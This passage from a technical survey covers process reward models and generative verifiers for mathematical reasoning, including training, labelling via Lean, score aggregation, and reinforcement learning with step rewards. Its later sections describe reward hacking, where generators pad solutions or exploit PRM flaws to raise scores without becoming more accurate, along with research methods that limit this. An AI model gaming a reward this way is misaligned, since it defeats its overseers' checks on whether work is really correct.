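A conventional PRM gives each step only a numerical score. If it scores the false step "4 × 6 = 26" at 0.9, the score doesn't show whether the PRM miscalculated the product or never calculated it. A generative verifier writes a critique before its verdict. For the same step, it might write that 4 × 6 is 24 and then mark the step incorrect. A critique is a chain of thought about a solution, so it can help a verifier for the same reasons that written steps help a generator.

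In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) compared a verifier that only output a number with one that reasoned in words, using a GSM8K problem. Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix for $10 and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but are 20% cheaper together. The bundle costs $16, so he saves $34. A model missed the word "each", priced the bundle at $8 and answered $42. The number-only verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999, while the generative verifier found the error and gave it 0.0015.

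### Training a model to write critiques

Zhang and colleagues treat the verdict as one more token to predict. The training text contains a problem x, a solution y, a critique v and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", followed by the right verdict. The loss also has a second part, so that the model keeps learning to solve problems:

loss = loss on critiques and verdicts + λ × loss on correct solutions,

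where λ sets the weight of the second part.

To judge a new solution, the model samples a critique, and the score is the probability it then gives to "Yes". Another critique may lead to another score, so the researchers averaged over K of them:

score(x, y) = (1/K) Σᵢ p(Yes | x, y, vᵢ).

They used K = 32. Averaging reduces the effect of any one faulty critique. A verifier that only outputs numbers gives the same score every time, so running it again adds nothing.

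A model wrote the training critiques. Keeping only those with the right verdict did not ensure they were good, because a model that guesses the verdict is right half the time. The researchers therefore showed the model a correct solution while it wrote, and left that solution out of the verifier's training data.

The resulting 9-billion-parameter verifier chose among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro and raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. It was trained only on grade-school problems, but it also raised the share on MATH-500 from 28% to 44.6%. Its judgments there could be close. One solution simplified −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2 instead of 3x/2 − 13. The verifier identified this mistake in one critique, but its average score for the solution was 0.438, so it must have judged the solution correct in many of its other critiques.

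### ThinkPRM and its thousand critiques

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, built ThinkPRM, a generative verifier that judges every step of a solution. In one example, the solution gives the surface area of a 4 by 2 by 2 block with a unit cube cut from one corner. ThinkPRM recalculates the uncut block's surface area as 40. It then accepts the solution's claim that the cut leaves the area unchanged, because the cut removes three small faces and exposes three new ones.

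ThinkPRM started from reasoning models, which already write long chains of thought. Prompting alone did not make these models good at judging steps. Changing a few words of the instructions could change the F1 score on ProcessBench by three or four points. Some models solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens.

To get training data, Khalifa and colleagues had the model QwQ-32B-Preview critique solutions from PRM800K. They kept a critique only if it was short enough, followed the required format and agreed with the human label on every step. They stopped at 1,000 critiques, which used about 8,000 step labels, or roughly 1% of PRM800K.

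The baseline was a discriminative PRM, which only outputs scores, trained from the same base model on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K's training set. ThinkPRM outperformed it by up to 8 points on ProcessBench and by about 5 points when the verifiers guided a beam search on MATH-500 problems. It also led by 8 points on physics questions and 4.5 on programming tasks, although both verifiers had trained only on mathematics. The physics test had only 86 questions, so its 8-point lead amounts to about seven questions.

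The 1% figure includes only human labels. The base model already had extensive training in reasoning, and a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the critiques. The experiment shows that a model that can already reason needs few step labels to become a good verifier.

Those step labels still mattered. In another experiment, the researchers ignored them and kept critiques whose last verdict matched the correctness of the final answer, though such critiques can still misjudge individual steps. This gave them 128,000 critiques, compared with 65,000 from filtering by step labels, but the resulting verifier was much worse.

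ThinkPRM can use extra computation in two ways. It can write several critiques and average their scores, or continue a single critique after a prompt such as "Let's verify again". Averaging four critiques instead of using one raised accuracy in beam search by more than five points. With the same number of tokens, averaging separate critiques worked about as well as extending a single one, or slightly better.

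Checking a solution in words takes far more computation than reading off a score. ThinkPRM's scores also tend to be close to 0 or 1, which makes them less useful for ranking solutions. Once ThinkPRM has marked a step incorrect, it is more likely to reject later steps, so one false alarm can lead to more.

### Labels from repeated checks

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, used neither human labels nor reference answers. Their method, originally called SPARK, has a model check each solution 16 times and takes a majority vote on every step. It then keeps one check that agrees with the vote on every step as a training example. The researchers did this for eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems and trained 14-billion-parameter verifiers on the results. Some of the verifiers give only a verdict on each step, and others also explain each verdict. The table shows their F1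 scores on ProcessBench.

| How the training labels were made | Verdicts only | Verdicts with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, with the reference answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| 16 checks, with a vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Voting over 16 checks made without the reference answer gave slightly better training data than a single check made with it. Rahman and colleagues explain that the reference answer biases the checking model, which tends to approve flawed steps when the solution's final answer is right and to reject sound steps when it is wrong. The comparison favours the first method, though, because nobody tried 16 checks with the reference answer.

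The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves. Single checks agreed with their labels on 76% of the steps, and the vote among 16 checks agreed on 89%. If each check had an independent 24% chance of being wrong on any step, the vote would have been right about 99% of the time. Most of the checks must therefore make the same mistakes on some steps, and adding more votes will not remove those mistakes.

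The verifiers that explained their verdicts did worse on ProcessBench in every comparison, so writing a critique does not always help. This may be partly because they started from an ordinary model rather than a reasoning model like ThinkPRM's. They were still more useful as a source of rewards for reinforcement learning.

### Grading proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2

A proof has no final answer to match, so a verifier has to judge the argument itself. Monte Carlo labels do not work for proofs because every rollout would be another proof that somebody has to check.

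Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write proofs and to judge them. As a verifier, it describes the faults it finds and then gives the whole proof one of three scores:

- 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous, with every step clearly justified
- 0.5 if the overall logic is sound but there are minor errors or omitted details
- 0 if the proof has a fatal error or a critical gap.

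DeepSeekMath-V2 is therefore not a PRM in the narrow sense. It can point to a faulty step, but it scores only the whole proof.

For training data, the researchers collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, had a model write proofs, and had experts score a sample of them. They then trained the verifier by reinforcement learning with the reward

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|),

where s is the expert's score, s′ is the verifier's score, and R_format is 1 if the reply has the required parts and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 0 earns 0.5.

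This reward doesn't depend on whether the faults the verifier reports are real. For example, an expert would give 0 to a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even if it only showed that 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16. A verifier that also gives it 0 gets the full reward, even if its stated reason is that 7 + 9 is not 16.

Shao and colleagues addressed this with meta-verification, a second check of whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Experts graded the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier on those grades. Its score then became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

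R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta.

If the meta-verifier correctly evaluates 7 + 9 as 16, R_meta is 0 and the verifier receives no reward. With this change, the meta-verifier's average quality rating for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, so the real improvement in quality may be smaller.

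The generator learned to judge its own work too. Without special training, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. The researchers therefore had it write a proof followed by an assessment, with the reward

R = R_format × [0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta],

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof and s′ is the generator's own. The table shows some possible rewards when the format is right.

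| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a proof fails, the generator receives a small reward for reporting the failure and none for claiming success. It receives the largest reward if it finds and fixes the flaws before it finishes.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find and expert labels more expensive. The researchers automated the labelling as follows:

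1. The verifier analyses each proof n times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the model assesses that analysis m times. The analysis counts as valid if most of the assessments confirm its findings.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis reports a valid fault, the label is 1.
5. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

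This relies on a specific fault being easier to confirm than to find. In the last two rounds of training, the procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but give no figure.

For the hardest contest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs to address the faults it had found, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it solved 11 of 12 problems completely and scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. Experts graded these proofs, so the results do not depend on the model's own judgment. But the contests took place before DeepSeek released the model, so it may have seen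 some of the problems in training.

### Voting and rejecting on any fault

DeepSeekMath-V2 accepts a proof in this search only if every check passes, whereas SPARK takes a majority vote. The stricter rule makes sense for subtle errors. Suppose a single check finds a certain flaw 30% of the time and wrongly rejects a sound proof 2% of the time. With nine independent checks, a majority vote catches the flaw only 10% of the time. Requiring all nine to pass catches it 96% of the time, but also rejects 17% of sound proofs.

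Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested both rules on proofs of olympiad problems. Majority voting made almost no difference, while rejecting a proof if any check found a fault kept improving results as they added checks. In their most efficient method, the model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops once it finds an error. With up to seven checks per proof, GPT-5-mini caught 82% of flawed proofs, up from about 66% with a single check, but accepted only 85% of correct proofs, down from 92%.

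### Labels from Lean

The labels for DeepSeekMath-V2 came from experts or from the model itself. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues instead used Lean to label the steps of proofs written in prose. They built their dataset, LeanPRM, in two stages:

1. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, proves a theorem in numbered steps. Each step pairs a sentence of ordinary prose with a piece of Lean code. The model does not find out whether Lean accepts the code, because it would then repair its mistakes or give up, and the dataset needs genuine mistakes.
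2. Lean checks the code. If a step fails, another model reads the error message and decides whether the mathematics is wrong or only the code. It gets one attempt to repair faulty code. If the whole proof passes, the model checks that the prose matches the code.

From about 17,800 theorems, this produced 10,634 usable proofs with 152,005 labelled steps. About 40% of the proofs contain an error. The researchers removed proofs in which a phrase in the faulty step, such as "does not follow", revealed the error, since a verifier could learn to look for the phrase.

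They then had Claude Opus 5 audit a sample without seeing the labels. It disputed one of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. In a second audit, it checked 30 flagged steps from each of several error classes. In four classes that mainly reflected trouble with Lean, such as applying a rewriting rule in the wrong direction, it judged 77% to 93% of the steps sound. The researchers removed all proofs whose first failure was in those four classes, which were more than a third of those labelled incorrect.

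Many doubtful labels probably remain, because Claude Opus 5 also judged that 43% of the flagged steps in the two largest classes of mathematical error were sound. With only 30 steps from each class, the true share could be from about a quarter to three-fifths, and Claude Opus 5 could also be wrong.

One of the researchers' own examples seems to have such a label. The theorem concerns 1,985 different numbers whose prime factors are all below 26. The proof sorts the numbers into 512 groups according to which of the nine primes below 26 appear an odd number of times in their factorizations. The product of any two numbers in the same group is a square. Step 5 is the argument that any collection of more than 512 numbers must include two from the same group, so one can keep removing such pairs until at most 512 numbers are left.

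LeanPRM labels step 5 an unjustified assumption, but the step is sound as written in prose. The Lean code evidently counted the square roots of the products instead of the pairs, and two pairs can share a root. For example, 1 × 16 and 2 × 8 both equal 4². In the prose, this mistake doesn't appear until step 6, the first step that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol flagged. The paper counts both models as wrong.

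### What training on LeanPRM changed

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to read a theorem and the prose steps, write its reasoning, and then label every step and the whole proof. It never sees the Lean code. For a proof with an error, its reward is

r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × (1 if the overall verdict is right, otherwise 0),

where R_c is the share of correct steps it labels correct and R_i the share of incorrect steps it labels incorrect. If steps 5 and 6 are incorrect and it flags only step 6, then R_c = 1, R_i = 0.5 and r = 0.65. The product prevents an easy shortcut: a verifier that labels every step the same way gets nothing for its step labels when a proof contains both kinds.

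The researchers also trained the same model with the same number of updates on PRM800K, and on solving problems with a reward for correct answers. Their own test set, LeanPRM-Bench, measures the share of proofs in which a verifier labels every step correctly. The other tests use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Training | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
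|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Solving problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |

Training on LeanPRM gave the best results on four of the five tests. The gain on LeanPRM-Bench is the least informative, because that set comes from the same process as the training data and shares its conventions and labelling errors. The results on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, where people judged the solutions, are better evidence that the verifier learned to check proofs. Commercial models that had no such training still did better on both.

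Training the model to solve problems raised its accuracy on its own validation problems from 30.0% to 47.5% but did not make it a better verifier.

On ProcessBench, LeanPRM hardly helped, and the verifier trained on PRM800K scored 8.1 points higher. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute most of this gap to LeanPRM's stricter treatment of missing justifications, which should make a verifier flag steps too early. In a separate, longer training run, the number of early flags rose from 158 to 379. This fits the explanation, but the training data also changed during that run, and nobody has examined whether missing justifications caused the early flags.

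It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from Lean. The researchers did not train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model instead, so some of the gain over PRM800K may come simply from training on proofs.

### Who checks the checker

A verifier that is similar to the generator may miss the errors the generator tends to make. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems, reports that early versions used one model both to write proofs and to check them. Even when writing and checking ran in separate calls, the model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, and the designers switched to more independent verification.

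Meta-verification adds another model that can make mistakes. One way to limit these mistakes is to give the model experts' findings to compare with the critique. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), the meta-verifier must treat the human labels as the truth and may not grade the proof again. It scores the critique 1, 0.75 or 0.5 depending on how well the critique matches the experts' findings, and 0 if the critique's overall verdict is wrong.

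But experts miss errors too. Huang and colleagues reviewed cases in which a model rejected a proof that the human graders of IMO-GradingBench had marked fully correct. In 8 of 10 such cases, Gemini 3 Pro found a critical error that the graders had overlooked. GPT-5 did so in 9 of 20 cases and found minor faults in another 9. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, made unfounded objections in 18 of 20. When a strong model disagrees with a human label, the label may therefore be wrong, and test scores can understate how good such models are.

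Proofs in research papers pose a different problem, because mathematicians leave many conventions unstated. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found that models often mistake harmless notation from a specialised field for an error. When GPT-5.4 judged each of 21 proofs as a whole, it classified 16 correctly on average, and it wrongly rejected valid proofs about as often as it accepted invalid ones. A system that worked through each proof in detail did better.

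### What a formal proof settles

A formal proof avoids most of these disputes because Lean's kernel checks it without relying on anyone's judgment. Translating prose into code is the difficult part. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) tested a method in which models translate solutions to MATH-500 problems into Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The method judged only 2% to 7% of the solutions correctly. Rejecting every solution would have scored higher, so failed translations must have counted as wrong judgments.

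They got much better results with a simpler formal language closer to ordinary mathematical writing. A model translates the solution into this language and checks each statement with algebra and logic software. This method judged 92% to 96% of the solutions correctly, compared with 88% to 91% for a model without the tools. On ProcessBench it scored 74.1, below the 78.3 of Qwen's best PRM, but it needed no training.

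*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) keeps the structure of a formal proof but uses prose instead of a formal language. A model rewrites the proof as blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then checks each block separately. This makes hidden assumptions easier to notice, but each verdict still depends on a model's judgment.

A complete Lean proof still leaves some questions for people to answer. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that, before the proof appeared, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask in such a case. Does the theorem as written in Lean mean the same as the original conjecture? Does the code compile? Does it contain a full proof of that theorem? And does it pass only because of a bug in the kernel? Software can answer the second and third questions,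 and independent kernels can help with the fourth, but the first takes someone who understands both the mathematics and the code.

The third question matters because Lean will compile a file, with a warning, even if the word "sorry" replaces a missing argument. A text search in LeanPRM found this placeholder in one training proof labelled correct.

After these checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). The checks established that the theorem is true, but the code does not show why. Alpöge had not released a written version because it was more than 250,000 pages long. According to Torres, a mathematician posted someone else's 940-page prose proof of the same hypothesis that day, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within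 hours.

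## Using step scores to choose, search and train

Lean gives one verdict on a whole proof, while a PRM scores each step. Researchers use these scores to choose among finished solutions, to guide the generator as it writes, and to train it. Choosing among finished solutions is the simplest use, but it requires a rule for combining each solution's step scores into a single number.

### From step scores to one score

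The usual ways to combine step scores into one score for a solution are to multiply them, take the lowest, or take the last. These rules can rank the same solutions differently. For example, if a process reward model (PRM) gives 0.94 to every step of a three-step solution and 0.98 to every step of a ten-step solution, multiplying ranks the three-step solution higher (about 0.83 versus 0.82), while the other two rules rank the ten-step solution higher (0.98 versus 0.94).

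| Solution | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps at 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Ten steps at 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The short solution has the higher product, and the long one has the higher minimum. The product falls with every added step, which makes sense if each step is another chance to go wrong, but it also penalises harmless text. If a model adds "24 is an even number" to the short solution and the PRM gives that step 0.99, the product drops by 1% and the minimum stays the same. The average score would go up, which becomes a problem when a model trains on that average.

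The right rule depends on what the scores estimate. The labels in PRM800K stop at the first error, so a PRM trained on them estimates pₜ, the probability that step t is correct if all the earlier steps are. Multiplying these probabilities gives

P(every step is correct) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T,

where T is the number of steps. The minimum is a rougher guide, because it gives only an upper limit on this product. Under Uesato and colleagues' rule, a label covers everything up to its step, so the last score is already the probability that the whole solution is correct. Multiplying those scores would count doubts about early steps several times.

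When a PRM is trained on Monte Carlo labels, each score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. Suppose the scores for a solution to a hard problem rise from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 by the last step. The product is 0.38 and the minimum is 0.5, although the finished solution is very probably right. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of how to develop PRMs, therefore recommend using the last score for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the product or minimum for PRMs trained on labels from people or a model acting as judge.

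Their results only partly support this advice. The table shows average accuracy on seven test sets when each PRM chose among eight solutions generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

| PRM | Source of step labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | rollouts | 65.4% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | rollouts | 64.1% | 64.2% | 64.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | rollouts | 63.9% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
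| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | rollouts | 63.1% | 64.9% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | people | 64.7% | 64.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | rollouts and a judge | 66.1% | 67.6% | 67.1% |

As expected, the last step's score worked worst for the two PRMs whose labels came from people or had passed a judge's check. But it worked best for only one of the four PRMs trained on rollouts alone, and even for that one, the product of the step scores did slightly better when a larger model wrote the solutions. Most of the differences are under two points, so testing all three rules on a given PRM seems safer than relying on the theory.

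### Voting, choosing and searching

Solution scores can be used in several ways. Majority voting, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022 under the name self-consistency, doesn't need scores.

- Majority voting: sample N solutions, ignore the working, and return the most common final answer.
- Weighted voting: sample N solutions, score each one, add up the scores of the solutions that share an answer, and return the answer with the highest total.
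- Best-of-N: sample N solutions, score each one, and return the solution with the highest score.
- Step-by-step search: sample several candidates for the next step, score them, keep the best, and repeat until the solution is complete. Greedy search keeps one candidate each time, and beam search keeps several.

Suppose a model writes six solutions to the pencil problem. Three give 14, with scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Two give 15, with scores of 0.8 and 0.7. One gives 17, and the verifier wrongly scores it 0.9. Majority voting returns 14. Weighted voting returns 15, which has a total score of 1.5, compared with 0.9 for 17 and 0.8 for 14. Best-of-N returns 17. A single overrated solution can make best-of-N return a wrong answer. Weighted voting usually fails only if the verifier overrates several solutions with the same wrong answer.

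Both kinds of voting need answers they can count, so they do not work for proofs. Best-of-N does, because it returns a whole solution.

### When a verifier beats a vote

Majority voting is hard to beat when the generator is good. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that it raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 77.9% to 86.7%. As the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the answer the generator gives most often, so more samples do not help on problems where that answer is wrong.

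A verifier can rescue a rare right answer, but only if it seldom accepts wrong ones. Let q be the share of solutions that are right, a the share of right solutions the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong ones it accepts. The share of accepted solutions that are right is then

qa / [qa + (1 − q)f].

If a verifier accepts 90% of right solutions (a) and 10% of wrong ones (f), then 90% of the solutions it accepts are right when half of all solutions are right, but only 32% are when one in twenty is. To reach 83% in the harder case, the verifier would have to accept just 1% of wrong solutions. Verifiers therefore need to be most accurate on the problems where voting fails.

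Zhang and colleagues compared voting against their own PRMs and a 72-billion-parameter ORM. The last column shows how often at least one sampled solution was right, which is the highest score any selection method could reach.

| Generator | Solutions | Majority vote | 7B PRM | 72B PRM | 72B ORM | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 8 | 66.2% | 67.6% | 69.3% | 68.9% | 74.7% |
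| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 8 | 70.2% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 70.8% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 64 | 56.3% | 56.1% | 59.2% | 60.5% | 76.3% |

The last row uses a different, harder set of problems, so it cannot be compared with the other two. The small PRM did slightly better than voting when a generator of its own size wrote eight solutions, but not when the generator was ten times larger. Nine other PRMs, including the one trained on PRM800K, did worse than voting even with the small generator.

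The individual test sets are small, but their results mostly fit the argument about rare answers. For 15 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, at least one of the 64 solutions was right. Voting chose the right answer for 5 of those 15, the large PRM for 7 and the ORM for 11. On the easier AMC 2023, voting scored 77.5%, better than both reward models.

An ordinary language model can also choose among solutions. Zhang and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview mark each step, and accuracy with the small generator was 65.3% when they picked the solution with the highest share of correct steps. That is a poor rule, since a ten-step solution with one fatal error still scores 90%. When the same model instead compared solutions in pairs, in a knockout tournament that took seven comparisons for eight solutions, accuracy rose to 67.6%. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge and the large generator, however,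 the tournament did slightly worse than the share of correct steps.

Search could improve on best-of-N because it can abandon a bad step before the model builds on it, but in practice the results have been modest. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight candidates for each step from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and kept the one their PRM scored highest. This method reached 66.6% across seven test sets with the large PRM and 63.5% with the small one. Voting reached 62.5%, and using the ORM to choose among eight complete solutions reached 66.5%.

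This comparison changes both the verifier and the method, so it does not isolate the effect of searching. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difference is small because the two methods generate about the same amount of text and because greedy search cannot go back if the highest-scoring step is wrong. They also point out that their PRM estimates whether a step is correct, while a search needs an estimate of whether the step leads toward a solution. Setlur and colleagues got better results by searching with a reward for progress, which fits this explanation.

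### Why best-of-N can mislead

Researchers often use best-of-N to test PRMs as well as to get better answers, ranking PRMs by how many right answers they select. This test is reasonable for someone who only wants right answers, but it is a misleading measure of how well a PRM checks steps.

Suppose a generator has written only solutions B, C and D to the pencil problem. A PRM that checks every step finds errors in all three, so its scores give no good reason to choose any of them. A PRM that checks only the last line chooses C, which ends with the correct answer, 15, and so succeeds on the test. The more often a generator reaches right answers through flawed steps, the more a PRM can improve its test results by overlooking the flaws.

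Zhang and colleagues found signs of this in their comparison of label sources. Their PRM trained on rollouts did best at choosing among eight solutions, with 65.9%, followed by those trained on a judge's labels (65.3%) and on human labels (64.9%). On ProcessBench, the order was reversed. Differences of half a point are weak evidence, but the contrast is clearer between the 72-billion-parameter PRM and ORM. They were 0.4 points apart in choosing among solutions, while on ProcessBench the PRM scored 78.3 and the ORM 38.9.

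A more direct test uses the 521 solutions in ProcessBench that have a right answer but a faulty step. Across all 521, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data found the faulty step in about 4% and the one trained on PRM800K in about 33%. Zhang and colleagues' final PRMs found it in 56% and 66%. A PRM that misses nearly all such errors can still get a respectable best-of-N score, because best-of-N scoring counts a solution as correct if its final answer is right.

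Zhang and colleagues also found that the final step got the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions for four of the PRMs they tested (EurusPRM-Stage1, EurusPRM-Stage2, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B). The final step usually states the answer, and the lowest step score largely determines a solution's overall score, whether that is the product or the minimum of the step scores. These PRMs were therefore scoring solutions mostly by their answers, much as an ORM would. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to tuning PRMs for best-of-N.

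The labels may be an equally important cause. Nothing remains to be completed after the final step, so its Monte Carlo label only records whether the answer is right. Earlier steps in a wrong solution often get positive labels because some rollouts from them reach the right answer. A PRM that has learned these labels well should therefore give many wrong solutions their lowest score at the final step, even without being tuned for best-of-N.

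### DeepSeek's case against process rewards

When a verifier supplies rewards for reinforcement learning, its mistakes affect what the generator learns, rather than just which solution is chosen. DeepSeek tried process reward models (PRMs) while developing R1 and gave them up for three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether a step is correct, because models label steps unreliably and human labelling does not scale. Third, a generator trained on a learned reward finds ways to exploit the reward's flaws. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that retraining the reward model takes a lot of computation and complicates training.

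Steps are hard to define and judge, as disagreements among experts and errors in Monte Carlo labels show, and this affects every use of PRMs. PRMs trained on imperfect labels can still be useful for choosing solutions. Reward hacking is the more specific objection to using them in training. In best-of-N, the generator stays the same, so the PRM only has to handle the mistakes that generator makes. In reinforcement learning, the generator changes in whatever direction raises its score, and it may soon write solutions unlike any in the PRM's training data.

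Rewarding only the answer is not entirely safe either. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, describe the problem with a short formula. Let α be the chance that the generator's reasoning is valid and ε the chance that flawed reasoning still reaches the right answer. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the expected reward for a right answer is

α + ε(1 − α).

A generator rewarded for correct final answers can raise its reward by reasoning validly more often or by reaching correct answers through flawed reasoning more often. Ye and colleagues had Claude examine 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Claude found flaws in 26% of the solutions with correct answers.

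### How generators exploit step scores

The simplest way to combine the two kinds of feedback is to add the average step score to the reward for a right answer. Ye and colleagues tried this with three generators, and each ended up less accurate than with the answer reward alone. The solutions kept getting longer, with wordy and repetitive steps. This is to be expected, because every easy step with a high score raises the average.

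Using the product of the PRM's step scores instead prevents this kind of padding but not reward hacking in general. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with this product as its only reward. The model's accuracy on GSM8K was 31.2%, compared with 71.1% after training on answers. During training on hard problems, the PRM's scores rose quickly while the share of correct answers hardly changed.

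Agrawal and colleagues confirmed the reward hacking with a second PRM that was not used in training. The solutions averaged 0.51 on the PRM that supplied the reward and 0.03 on the second. With their own method, which uses step scores more sparingly, the averages were 0.20 and 0.14. Both trained models solved fewer than 2% of these problems, so the higher score did not come with more correct answers.

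The damage was much smaller for a larger model. When Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the product alone, it averaged about one point less than with answer rewards. DeepSeek's objection therefore holds up, but how serious the hacking gets seems to depend heavily on the generator.

### Tying step scores to the answer

Most later work keeps the reward for right answers and limits the influence of the step scores. PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards), which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead tries to keep the PRM up to date. It uses the kind of step reward that Yuan and colleagues derived from outcome labels. Reinforcement learning produces new outcome labels all the time, so the PRM can keep learning alongside the generator. Ye and colleagues object that a PRM trained this way never gets accurate information about individual steps.

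Their own method, PROF, uses the PRM to select training examples and never as a reward:

1. Sample a group of solutions to a problem and check their answers.
2. Average each solution's step scores, with a penalty for solutions that have only one step or too many.
3. Rank the solutions with right answers separately from those with wrong answers.
4. Keep the right-answer solutions with the highest averages. Of the others, keep either the ones with the lowest averages or a random selection, so that the two kinds are as balanced as possible.
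5. Train on the remaining solutions with the usual reward for right answers.

If the process reward model (PRM) overrates a wrong solution, the generator still gets no reward for it. Ranking all the solutions together worked worst of the variants tested, probably because wrong solutions often contain several correct steps that raise their average scores.

PROGRS, from Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, does add step scores to the training signal, but centres them among the wrong solutions. If S is a solution's overall process score, the advantage of a wrong solution is

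A = A_outcome + λ × (S − average S of the wrong solutions in the group),

where λ sets the weight of the process score. Right solutions get λ × S without the subtraction. In one example, the model had to maximise an expression in four positive numbers. It assumed that all four were equal and got 3/4, although the true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The argument looked orderly and scored 0.736. The other wrong solutions had also scored well, so the average was 0.643 and the solution's bonus was only 0.093.

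Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that centring reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average. This doesn't seem right, because the subtraction applies only to wrong solutions. Let ∇ log π(o) be the change in the weights that makes solution o more likely. Averaged over many groups of K solutions,

Σ ∇ log π(o) over the wrong solutions = K × ∇P(wrong answer).

Giving every wrong solution the same bonus therefore pushes the generator towards wrong answers, which counteracts the reward for right ones. Centring removes this push, and that is probably a bigger reason it helps than the reduction in noise.

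VeriGate, from Agrawal and colleagues, uses the PRM only when final answers give no training signal. If all the solutions in a GRPO group are wrong, every advantage is 0. When each solution is correct with probability p, all G solutions in a group are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᴳ, which is 66% for p = 5% and G = 8. The 1.5-billion-parameter model got only wrong answers on 46% of its MATH training problems at the start and on 40% after one pass of ordinary training.

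VeriGate leaves GRPO unchanged for groups with both right and wrong answers. For groups with only wrong answers, it gives each step the sum of its own score and all later ones:

cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_T.

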